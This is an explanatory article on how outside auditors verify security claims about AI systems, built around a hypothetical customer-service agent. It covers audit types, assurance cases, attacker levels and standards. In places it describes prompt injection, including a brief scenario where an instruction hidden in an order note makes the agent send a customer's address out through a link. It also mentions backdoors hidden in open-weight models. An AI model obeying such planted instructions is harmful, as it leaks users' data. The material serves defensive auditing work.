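# Third-party verification of security assurance claims for AI systems

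## What a security claim about an AI system is and who checks it

Third-party verification of AI security claims means that someone outside a company checks whether its AI system is as secure as the company says. A security claim is a statement that a named AI system keeps a named asset safe from a named kind of attacker under stated conditions. For example, "A customer who is logged in to our assistant cannot use the chat window to read another customer's orders" meets this definition and can be checked, whereas "Our assistant is secure" is too vague.

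Most people who depend on such claims cannot check them. A hospital that buys the assistant, or an insurer that covers it, cannot see the vendor's logs, code or internal test results, and the vendor often has good reason to keep them confidential. An independent auditor examines this material and gives the outsiders a conclusion, as financial auditors have long done. The practice is new for AI, but demand is rising. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that six large AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

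A hypothetical vendor sells a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The vendor makes three claims. The identity claim is that the model running is the one reviewers examined. The separation claim is that one customer's data cannot reach another customer. The injection claim is that incoming text cannot make the agent leak data.

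ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, defines verification in its vocabulary for checking claims as confirming through objective evidence that a claim is true. It applies the word to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. It uses "validation" for claims about future use, and validation confirms only that the claim is plausible. The vendor's claims involve both, because a buyer wants to know that the agent will not leak data next month, while an auditor can confirm only how it behaved up to the day of the check.

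### What there is to protect

An AI system has the same assets to protect as any online service, plus a few of its own. The most distinctive are the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the vendor's filters and monitoring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two leading AI companies have lost research-related intellectual property to theft, and they think unreported cases are likely.

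Training data needs protection because it may contain private records and because an intruder who alters it can alter what the model learns. Users' data can leak through a poorly guarded database, as in any service, but also through the model's own answers. An intruder in the serving infrastructure, meaning the machines and software that load the model and pass messages to it, can read traffic or swap one model for another. If the system is an agent, its actions also need protection. The customer-service agent has permission to issue refunds, so an attacker who can steer it doesn't need a password to the payment system. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in the model's input to make the system act against its operator's wishes.

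Showing that a company protects one asset proves little about whether it protects the others. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-engineered public interface and poorly guarded storage for its model weights. An auditor who examined only the interface would reach a favourable finding that was correct but nearly useless, because it would not cover the weights.

Security differs from safety in general because it assumes an adversary. If an agent deletes a customer's record by mistake, that is a safety failure, but if it does so because of instructions in a hostile email, that is a security failure, even though the damage is the same. Auditors therefore can't rely on error rates from ordinary traffic to judge security. If a message that causes a failure comes up only once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Deliberate misuse, such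 as a paying customer using a model to plan a cyberattack on someone else, also involves an adversary, but the target is outside the system, and Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate category from information security.

### First, second and third parties

ISO sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the system, for instance when a vendor's security team attacks an AI agent before release. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the system, such as a bank that sends its engineers to examine the agent before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the system.

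Under this definition, an outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control still performs a first-party check. A regulator that acts to protect consumers counts as a second party, since it represents users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines "third-party" more broadly, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include the vendor's own internal audit department.

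The main argument for self-assessment is that insiders have better access. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones and noted that insiders can get at the relevant material. It still judged internal evaluations unlikely to be sufficient, because a company that evaluates itself may be more forgiving than an outsider. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders lack this conflict of interest but often also lack the access needed to judge the risk. Independence alone therefore does not make a check worth much, since a third party who sees only the public product may know less about the system than any of the vendor's engineers.

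### The forms an outside check takes

A vendor may advertise any of five quite different exercises as independent verification.

In an accountant's examination, the vendor's management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls, the safeguards meant to make a claim true, work. The accountant tests the controls and issues an opinion. SOC 2 is a widely used examination of this kind. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the fuller version of the SOC 2 report contains management's description and assertion, the accountant's opinion, and the tests and their results. Only parties who know the system well enough may use the report. Practitioners interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* expect examinations of AI to borrow from this format. Accountants call the result an attestation,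 but hardware engineers use the same word for a signed statement from a processor about the software it is running, so "audit report" is a clearer name for the accountant's document.

A body that certifies a management system examines the organisation's policies, division of responsibility and handling of risk, and issues a certificate with a stated scope. A certified vendor could still sell a customer-service agent that leaks data. ISO (2025) sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems against its standard ISO/IEC 42001, including rules on surveillance after the first audit, re-certification, and suspension of a certificate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, describes such a certificate as evidence of the process by which an organisation governs its systems, whereas an assurance engagement on one system can address that system's conduct.

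In product conformity assessment, the assessor tests or inspects the product being sold and issues a certificate for it. *What is certification* (2021), from IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, describes product certification as verifying that a product, which may be a service or a process, meets specified requirements. ISO reserves "certification" for third parties and calls a provider's own statement a "declaration", as in a vendor's "declaration of conformity".

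A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as gaining assurance in a system by "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with an adversary's tools and techniques. The testers examine what is within the agreed scope and report the weaknesses they find. The UK government's *Penetration testing* also includes options for mitigation in the report. A report that lists no weaknesses shows only that these testers found none in the time they had.

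In a model evaluation, evaluators measure what a model does by sending it a set of inputs and scoring the outputs. They write up the scores in their own report or in the developer's system card, a document about the model's behaviour and risks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models this way before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. But the model is only one part of the product, so testing the model behind the customer-service agent doesn't show who can read the order database.

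Kim and colleagues, following earlier work by Mökander, distinguish audits of process from audits of technology and want both in one exercise. Their argument is sound up to a point, because a test covers only the system as it stood, and good process is some reason to expect the next version to hold up too. But they concede that they have not shown that a better company process causes a better system. Until someone does, process evidence is weak support for a claim about what a particular agent will do.

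### How strong the conclusion is

Two audit reports on the same claim can justify very different degrees of confidence in it. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, an accountant may offer reasonable or limited assurance. According to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though never to zero. The accountant can then write that "in our opinion" the vendor's assertion is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the accountant runs fewer or different tests, or uses smaller samples, and writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

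To give limited assurance on the separation claim, an auditor might question the engineers, read 20 conversations and see no stray data. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also test the access rules on every database the agent can reach. ICAEW warns that the level of confidence provided by limited assurance varies widely, so a plain description of the work done is more informative than the label. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the most advanced AI companies.

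Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would do its job when it runs, and it has operated effectively if it ran properly throughout the period under review. For example, if a vendor filters outgoing messages to catch card numbers, an auditor would assess the design by checking whether the filter recognises card numbers, and the operating effectiveness by checking whether it was switched on for every message since January.

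An auditor can report on a single date or on a period. For the identity claim, the first would establish that the right model was running on 1 March, and the second that it ran from 1 March to 31 August. Accountants combine this choice with the choice of what to examine in two types of SOC report. According to AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports*, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls, and a Type 2 report adds their operating effectiveness over a period. The Labor Department's comparison ties Type 1 to a specified date, so a buyer who receives a Type 1 report learns that the safeguards looked right on that date.

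### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules in code. If only the account holder may open an order, some line of code compares two account numbers, and an auditor can find, read and test that line. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, which adjusts its weights to improve its outputs. No line in the model forbids it to reveal an address, so the auditor can infer the rule only from how the model behaved on the inputs that somebody tried.

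This affects some claims more than others. The vendor can support the separation claim with a database that gives the agent only the current customer's records, and an auditor can check that restriction as they would any other code. The injection claim is much harder to check if it depends on how the model responds to hostile text. Vendors therefore make the auditor's job much easier when they move a safeguard out of the model and into conventional software.

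Most chat systems also choose each word partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. Even an auditor who has already thought of an attack may therefore need to try it many times. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 tries will miss it about 37% of the time, and the auditor needs roughly 300 tries to bring that down to 5%.

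AI systems keep changing after they are assessed. Vendors often replace the model, and even when they keep it, they edit its standing instructions, connect new tools, loosen a filter or route some users elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A Type 2 report on the first half of the year may therefore not describe the agent now in use.

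Finally, the vendor may not control the most important part of its product. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that assurance was easier when software did one task on in-house machines or a single supplier's equipment. Many AI products now run on a general-purpose model from another company. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

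Davis and colleagues would like AI auditors to adopt aviation's rule for assembled systems, which is to test for a fault at the level where it would occur. A fault in the whole system, for example, calls for a test of the whole system. AI practice is not yet close to this. They cite a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. In their own review of 4,259 documents, they found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work together, and about two thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Their search dates from November 2024, so it misses two years of active research.

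### The order of the work

An outside check starts with the claim, which the vendor and the auditor have to make specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. Next they choose the criteria, which are the written requirements the auditor will judge against. Under ISO's definition of an audit, the criteria come before any evidence is gathered. The vendor, or whoever commissions the check, appoints an auditor with the right skills and enough independence.

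An audit starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to collect. Software can produce a lot of it without human judgement, such as fingerprints of the model files, scan results and configuration readings from the surrounding systems. Some of it comes with cryptographic signatures or mathematical proofs that outsiders can recheck. Testers then attack the system, and the auditor uses interviews and samples to examine what software cannot settle and judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. Finally, the auditor signs a report that states its scope and which changes to the system would make it lapse.

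## Turning a claim into something an auditor can test

To make a security claim testable, the vendor has to specify the asset it is protecting, the attacker it has in mind, the parts of the system it is responsible for, the conditions under which the claim holds, and how much failure it will accept. It then has to explain why its evidence supports the claim. Engineers call this explanation an assurance case, and they developed it for safety in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

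### Asset, attacker, boundary, conditions and threshold

The hypothetical vendor of the customer-service agent downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on old support conversations. It runs the model on processors rented from a cloud company and sells the agent to online shops, whose customers write to the agent about their orders.

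In the separation claim, "data" might mean only order records, or it might also include conversations and the copies of both in the vendor's logs. The attacker might be a customer typing into the chat window, an engineer at the vendor, or a technician at the cloud company. A database rule that stops the customer won't stop an engineer who can change the rule. The vendor can find attacks to consider in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and in guidance such as MITRE's *SAFEAI*.

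A vendor can most easily make itself look good through its choice of boundary. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) ask the organisation to list the components in scope, such as the model, document retrieval, connected tools, logging and human oversight. If the invented vendor leaves the cloud company off its list, its claim becomes much easier to defend. This is legitimate as long as the claim includes the assumption that the cloud company is honest, so that a buyer can decide whether to accept that assumption. A vendor seeking certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, must also decide what is in scope. The conditions then specify the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and the dates.

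The threshold is harder to set, because no finite number of tests can prove that something "cannot" happen. The vendor can reasonably set it at zero leaks for a database rule, since the auditor can read the rule. For the model's own behaviour, the vendor has to choose a tolerable failure rate. Lupo and colleagues let management pick the figure, and give the example of preventing a model's false statements in 98% of observed events. That kind of figure is a poor threshold for security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, 50 tries give about a 64% chance of at least one success. It makes more sense to state the threshold as how much attacker effort the system should withstand.

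A testable version of the separation claim might read as follows. Between 1 March and 31 August, a person logged in to one account could not obtain another account's name, address, orders or conversations from version 4 of the agent, whatever text they sent through the chat window. The claim assumes that the cloud company's staff are honest. It fails if two skilled testers who know the design obtain one such record in 80 hours.

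### How an assurance case works

The vendor puts the claim at the top and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. The answers are smaller claims, which the vendor keeps dividing until a piece of evidence can settle each one. At each division, it writes down the argument, which is the reason the smaller claims together establish the larger one. It also records the context, meaning the definitions, boundary and assumptions the reader needs to understand the claim. Finally, it looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

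Suppose the vendor claims that the agent can read only the current customer's records, and offers the database's access rules as evidence. The vendor argues that a model cannot reveal records it never receives. But the agent may also search an index of past conversations, which the access rules may not cover. This is a defeater because the claim doesn't follow from the access rules, even though the vendor described them accurately. Other defeaters challenge the evidence (the rules came from a test database) or contradict the claim (a tester obtained another customer's address). The vendor can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim.

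Two notations for drawing such cases are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, shows claims as "goals" in rectangles, reasoning as "strategies" in parallelograms and evidence as "solutions" in circles. It also has symbols for context, assumptions and undeveloped parts. Claims-arguments-evidence, associated with the London consultancy Adelard, has three main kinds of node and leaves more of the detail to the accompanying text. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 allows either notation. It requires a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions but sets no requirement on their quality, so a weak case can conform.

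The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its product testing on claims-arguments-evidence. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a policy report, describes the approach as resting on "explicit, goal-based assurance arguments". NCSC publishes principles for a class of technology and breaks each into claims. The vendor then writes claims for its own product and takes them to an approved test facility. According to NCSC, the facility produces documents that help the vendor tell customers about the remaining risks.

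NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) applies this to products with a public connection. One principle is that only authorised users have access to the product's data and functions. It is divided into seven claims, including that users can reach only what their role requires and that the product logs access. The assessor may inspect documents, interview people or audit test results. When the evidence does not fully support a claim, the assessor traces the gap up the tree and interprets what it means for the principle, usually as a risk.

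The scheme would suit the separation claim better than the injection claim. One of the scheme's claims is that the software validates the data it receives. A program can validate a postcode because postcodes follow set rules, but a hostile email to the customer-service agent is valid English, and no comparable rule separates it from an honest complaint.

Writing the case can be useful even when the product is sound. *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets*, by the testing firm NCC Group, describes a client that had safeguards in place, but most of the detail was undocumented and known only to its technical team. Customers' procurement staff had no clear way to assess the safeguards. NCC Group sells these assessments, so its account is hardly neutral, but the problem is believable for a small vendor.

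### The three claims taken apart

The invented vendor's case might begin like this.

| Claim | Sub-claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The vendor recorded which model files the reviewers examined | Fingerprints of the files, taken at the review |
| Identity | The rented machines load only those files | Signed statements from the processors about the software they are running |
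| Identity | All customer traffic goes to those machines | Routing settings and logs for the whole period |
| Separation | The database gives the agent only the current customer's records | Access rules, and attempts to get round them |
| Separation | No cache, search index or stored memory carries data between accounts | A map of data flows, checked against the running system |
| Separation | The model cannot recite customer records from its fine-tuning data | A search of that data for personal details, and attempts to extract them |
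| Injection | The vendor knows every route by which outside text enters | A list of inputs, including attachments and order notes |
| Injection | The model ignores hostile instructions in that text | Attacks by testers who know the defences |
| Injection | A model that obeys them still has no way to send data out | Tool permissions and network rules |

The identity claim holds only if all three of its sub-claims hold. If the vendor sends a tenth of its traffic to another machine, the claim fails even if the fingerprints on the rest match perfectly. A complete identity case shows only that the model is the one the reviewers examined. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour in the open-weight model before the vendor downloaded it, the reviewers may have missed it, and the fingerprints will still match.

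The injection claim, by contrast, would hold even if the model obeyed every hostile instruction, provided the agent had no way to send data to an attacker. The vendor could then accept a modest result on the model's resistance and focus on permissions. But the agent has to reply to customers, and its replies can leak data. An attacker who hides an instruction in an order note might get the agent to include a link in its reply that sends the customer's address to the attacker's website when clicked. The argument therefore also needs a sub-claim about what replies may contain, which the table lacks. Auditors should expect similar gaps in a first draft.

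### Grading a claim by the attacker it withstands

A security claim may hold against an amateur but not against an intelligence service. In their 2024 report on securing model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described five classes of attacker by staff, time and budget, and proposed a security level to match each.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
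|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some professional knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
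| 5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions become more tentative as the levels rise. A system at level 1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its class. An auditor could imitate a level 2 attacker fairly directly by hiring one capable person for several weeks, but no auditor can hire the 1,000 specialists needed to imitate a level 5 attacker. At that level, the auditor must check which protective measures exist and then rely on an argument that they would be enough.

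The levels concern the theft of weights, so they can't be used directly to grade the hypothetical vendor's three claims. The vendor can still use the levels' attacker classes to make its claims much more informative, for example by changing "resists injection" to "resists injection by one capable professional working for several weeks".

Several groups have built on the scale since 2024. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They use the same attackers as the original scale but define separate levels for this asset, because an employee can give away a technique in conversation, which is hardly possible with a file of weights. A company might sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, so "we are at level 4" is incomplete unless the company names the asset.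 The experts they consulted rated some attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that their lists of measures are benchmarks, not a complete standard.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write a standard for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Some of their draft requirements are easy to check. For example, links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth must prevent anyone from copying the weights out even if other defences fail. Others depend on unsolved problems. They consider the best available methods for detecting hostile content in outside data insufficient against sophisticated attackers,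 and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

Makers of commercial AI processors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. If the invented vendor's claim covers attacks by a technician at the cloud company who can open the machine, the processor's built-in protections will not be enough to support the claim.

AI companies have adopted the names of RAND's security levels more readily than the detailed measures behind them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework referred to levels 2, 3 and 4 without specifying the measures that would meet them. The company explained that it expected those measures to "evolve substantially". A commentary on the next revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders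 and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google DeepMind's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate instead of applying the recommended level, for instance because its security matches what others apply to similar models. This flexibility may be justified, but an auditor who found the recommended measures missing could not conclude that the company had broken its own framework.

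### Adding up the results by machine

An assurance case on paper goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the system. Two recent proposals would use software to keep the case current, and both need a way to combine many small results into one verdict.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework. Its basic unit is a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file, so nobody can reuse a result for a new version of the model unnoticed. When one component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

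Zhao demonstrates the framework on a chatbot that answers from a store of documents. The store begins with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 rated 80%. The software records the weighted average, 92%. Later, monitoring of live answers shows the error rate rising from 2% to 5%. The policy requires less than 3%, so the software alerts the engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate has passed a second limit of 4%.

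An average of this kind is reasonable for accuracy across ordinary questions but not for security, because an attacker who can steer the chatbot towards the 2,000 weaker documents faces the 80% figure for those documents, whatever the average is. Zhao also offers a rule that takes the lowest value, so two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a combined system a score of 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but it can be too high. If the system works only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it may work on only 40% of inputs.

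Under Zhao's third rule, a logical "and", a high-level claim is valid only if the software has verified every claim beneath it. This is the natural rule for the identity claim. Zhao concedes that the framework works best for "quantifiable and certain evidence". Where numerical evidence is not enough, Zhao suggests adding signed expert reviews that can block a release.

Lupo and colleagues arrange claims in a tree and calculate a score at every node. In their worked example, an invented firm with 2,000 staff is introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and has built an agent called PolicyHelper. They start from a guardrail in a voluntary Australian government standard, under which organisations should protect their AI systems and manage their data. The firm's board turns this into a claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper maintain "data protection and adversarial resistance"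 throughout their life.

Seven tests supply the evidence. Four concern data protection, such as whether files carry sensitivity labels, and their weighted score is 0.85 against a threshold of 0.80. Three concern hostile users. In one of those, an automated tool tried to inject instructions ten times and succeeded three times, for a score of 0.70. Better results on the other two tests lift this branch to 0.77, which is still below its threshold of 0.80, so the branch fails. The overall score gives data protection a weight of 0.60 and hostile users 0.40:

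0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 ≈ 0.818

The board had set the pass mark at 0.80, and the verdict is "Green with Exceptions".

The arithmetic is correct, but the verdict contradicts the board's claim of both data protection and adversarial resistance, because the system had just failed on adversarial resistance. The injection test counts for half of a branch worth 0.40, or 0.20 of the total. If every injection succeeded and the other six tests were perfect, the system would still pass with an overall score of 0.80.

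Lupo and colleagues also describe the calculation in two incompatible ways. In one passage, each parent node receives only a pass or a fail from the nodes below it. Under that rule, the firm would score 0.60, well below the pass mark. In the worked example, the parent receives their scores instead, so a surplus in one branch can offset a near miss in the other.

They acknowledge the danger that adding up results dilutes local failures. To counter it, the software records each failure as an exception, the failed branch triggers compulsory repair work, and management can see both. This protects a manager who reads the details more than a buyer who sees only a colour, and it would help even less at the higher levels they envisage, where one display would summarise hundreds of agents. Their evidence that the method works is also thin. They rated it above 13 existing frameworks, but on a scale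 they designed themselves, a bias they admit.

For security claims, it is safer to have software collect the results and check them against their thresholds, and to fail a claim whenever a necessary sub-claim fails. Many claims will fail as a result. The vendor can then fix the fault or make a narrower claim, and an assessor can explain how much any remaining failure matters, as assessors do in the British scheme.

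### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that assurance cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. The person writing the case starts from the desired conclusion and works down to the evidence for it, and the finished argument may look complete because nobody looked for what was missing. That person also usually works for the company that wants to sell the system.

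The Nimrod disaster supports this objection. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was meant to identify. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades. The review also criticised the independent adviser, so involving an outsider had not solved the problem.

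Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors should have to search for defeaters and show how they resolved each one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make this part of their method, Assurance 2.0. The author's task shifts from collecting support to answering objections, and the auditor gets a list of objections and answers to check. However, this reply rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and a vendor that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it has already answered. The reply is more convincing when someone with no stake in the sale writes some of the defeaters.

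In the Copilot example, the three successful injections would count as a defeater of the claim to adversarial resistance. If every defeater must be answered, a high score for file labels could not offset them. The claim would remain unresolved until the firm either repaired the agent and repeated the attack, or stopped claiming that the agent resists such attacks.

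## Choosing the standard to audit against

The vendor of the customer-service agent could propose its own three claims as the audit criteria, but many buyers prefer a published standard because it lets them compare vendors. Published standards don't closely match claims like these. Some cover how a company manages AI, others cover the safeguards around a service, and very few cover the product itself. A vendor that chooses a standard that doesn't cover its claims can pass an honest audit and still have no evidence for what it told its buyers.

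### Standards for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. ISO/IEC 27001 is an older standard that does the same for information security. The main clauses of both cover leadership, planning, risk assessment, internal audit and improvement. Each also has an annex of controls, with 38 in ISO/IEC 42001 and 93 in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. The organisation chooses from these controls based on its risks and must justify any it leaves out.

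A certification body carries out the audit. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, first checks that the certification body is competent. For AI, ICAEW points to ISO/IEC 42006 as the basis for this check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and the design of the management system, and in stage 2 they check whether it works in practice. According to startiso's training course *Module 5*, the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a fuller audit before it expires. ISO/IEC 27001 follows the same cycle.

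Neither standard sets a level of security that a product must reach. The organisation chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk, and the auditors check that it applied the threshold consistently. Sensiba, an accounting firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, concedes that the standard does not measure "whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". Sensiba also sells audits against AIUC-1, which is meant to measure this. ISO/IEC 27001 is somewhat more useful for the separation claim, because its annex includes controls on access rights and logging. Its auditors would probably look at how the vendor grants access to the order database, but they would sample the vendor's routines rather than try to see another customer's orders.

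### SOC 2 and its revision

A SOC 2 examination assesses the controls around a service. Only a licensed independent accountant may perform one, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor that cares about the separation claim should add at least confidentiality.

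The criteria are broad, and one, for example, concerns restricting access to information. The vendor writes its own controls to meet each criterion, and the accountant tests those controls, so two vendors with favourable SOC 2 reports may have quite different safeguards. A Type 2 report usually covers six to twelve months, according to Fini, a vendor of customer-service agents. The report has no expiry date, but it describes a period that is already over, and buyers commonly expect a new one every year.

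The AICPA is rewriting the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the October draft merges overlapping criteria, drops others and adds "points of focus" on several AI risks, including prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and model monitoring. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and vendors may adopt them earlier.

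This change is limited because, under the existing criteria, a point of focus helps people apply a criterion, but neither the vendor nor the accountant has to address every one. If the AICPA keeps that rule, an accountant could still give a favourable opinion on an agent without examining any defence against prompt injection.

In November the AICPA published a second draft, on how a company should describe its system in the report. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers that consultation. A buyer relies on the system description to learn whether the examination covered the agent's search index and conversation logs or only the database. A third project revises the general rules for such examinations. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* reports that the responsible board was still discussing comments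 on it in August. A vendor that commissions a SOC 2 report in December 2026 therefore gets one under the old criteria, and has to raise prompt injection itself.

### Catalogues of AI controls

A catalogue lists safeguards but does not necessarily lead to a certificate. Auditors can use one to find gaps in a vendor's controls, or take parts of it as audit criteria.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix's first version, from 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains, and version 1.1 comes with auditing guidelines for each role in the supply chain. The hypothetical vendor is an application provider, but it also fine-tuned its model, so some of a model provider's duties probably apply to it too. The online shops that buy the agent are AI customers.

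For a control on planning independent assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell the auditor to confirm that the audit plan covers AI features and the outside components they depend on, and then to verify the assessment results, including security tests. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for customers to have an independent assessment at least once a year, free from the influence of the people who run the AI systems.

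The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* includes a step in which the auditor examines SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar reports where they exist. Relying on these reports saves work, but it can give false comfort, because the earlier auditors may not have tested the model's resistance to hostile text.

Vendors can publish their results in the alliance's STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI services and their security documents. The registry accepts self-assessments as well as certificates, so a listing alone doesn't show that a third party checked anything.

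NIST, the US standards institute, has two projects in this area. Its control overlays, proposed in 2025, adapt its SP 800-53 controls to particular uses of AI, with separate overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Its Cyber AI Profile, published as a draft the same year, organises AI security under the headings of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Only the first bears directly on the customer-service agent. NIST does not offer certification against either document.

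HITRUST, an American certification company with roots in healthcare, does issue certificates. It lists 44 AI-specific controls and maps each to a threat. A HITRUST-authorised assessor checks the vendor's system, and HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general HITRUST certification the vendor combines it with.

HITRUST's unusually detailed evidence requirements show how much of the assessment concerns process. For the requirement to test the AI system by attacking it, the assessor looks for "a written or undocumented policy" and checks how often the vendor dealt with the problems testers found. The assessor can score all of this without attacking the agent. HITRUST also advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments have had no breach. A buyer can learn little about AI agents from this figure, because it covers HITRUST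 certifications in general and companies that pay for a demanding certificate may already have been more careful than others.

### Technical requirements

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 as a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. It builds on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For instance, a developer that supplies model components to others shall publish their cryptographic hashes, which would help the vendor support its identity claim if the developer of its open-weight model complied. The standard only recommends using independent security testers. A vendor can declare its own compliance, so a buyer should ask who checked that the vendor meets the standard.

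OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, writes the AI Security Verification Standard as numbered instructions to a tester, each with a level. The first instruction in the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* is to verify that the system enforces safeguards against producing forbidden kinds of content. This form suits an auditor better than a general principle because each item leads to a check, but it leaves open how many failures the tester should tolerate. OWASP doesn't issue certificates, and an outside firm that uses the standard has to explain its own sampling and pass marks.

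European law may eventually make a technical standard of this kind much more important. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* explains that Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Synack, which sells security testing, argues that only adversarial tests can show that a system meets these requirements. The Act is less specific. It calls for measures against attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate, and leaves the detail to standards.

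The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. Once they finish it and the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Until then, an auditor can use the draft as a guide but can't offer that presumption. The customer-service agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering shoppers or issuing refunds.

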